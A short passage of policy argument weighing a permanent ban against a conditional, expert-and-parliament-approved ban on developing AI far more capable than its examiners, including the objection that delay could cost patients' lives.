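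Supporters of a permanent ban can object that nobody could ever prove the safety of a system far cleverer than its examiners. If they are right, and the examiners are honest and competent, the conditional ban will last as long as a permanent one. The danger is that examiners will accept a false proof, perhaps under pressure from a company or government that wants to win a race. That is a good reason to require two parliaments to agree as well as the experts.

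People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely would reject even the conditional ban, because patients could die while companies tried to satisfy the examiners. They may care about future generations as much as the ban's supporters do, and expect most future people to be grateful for an early start.
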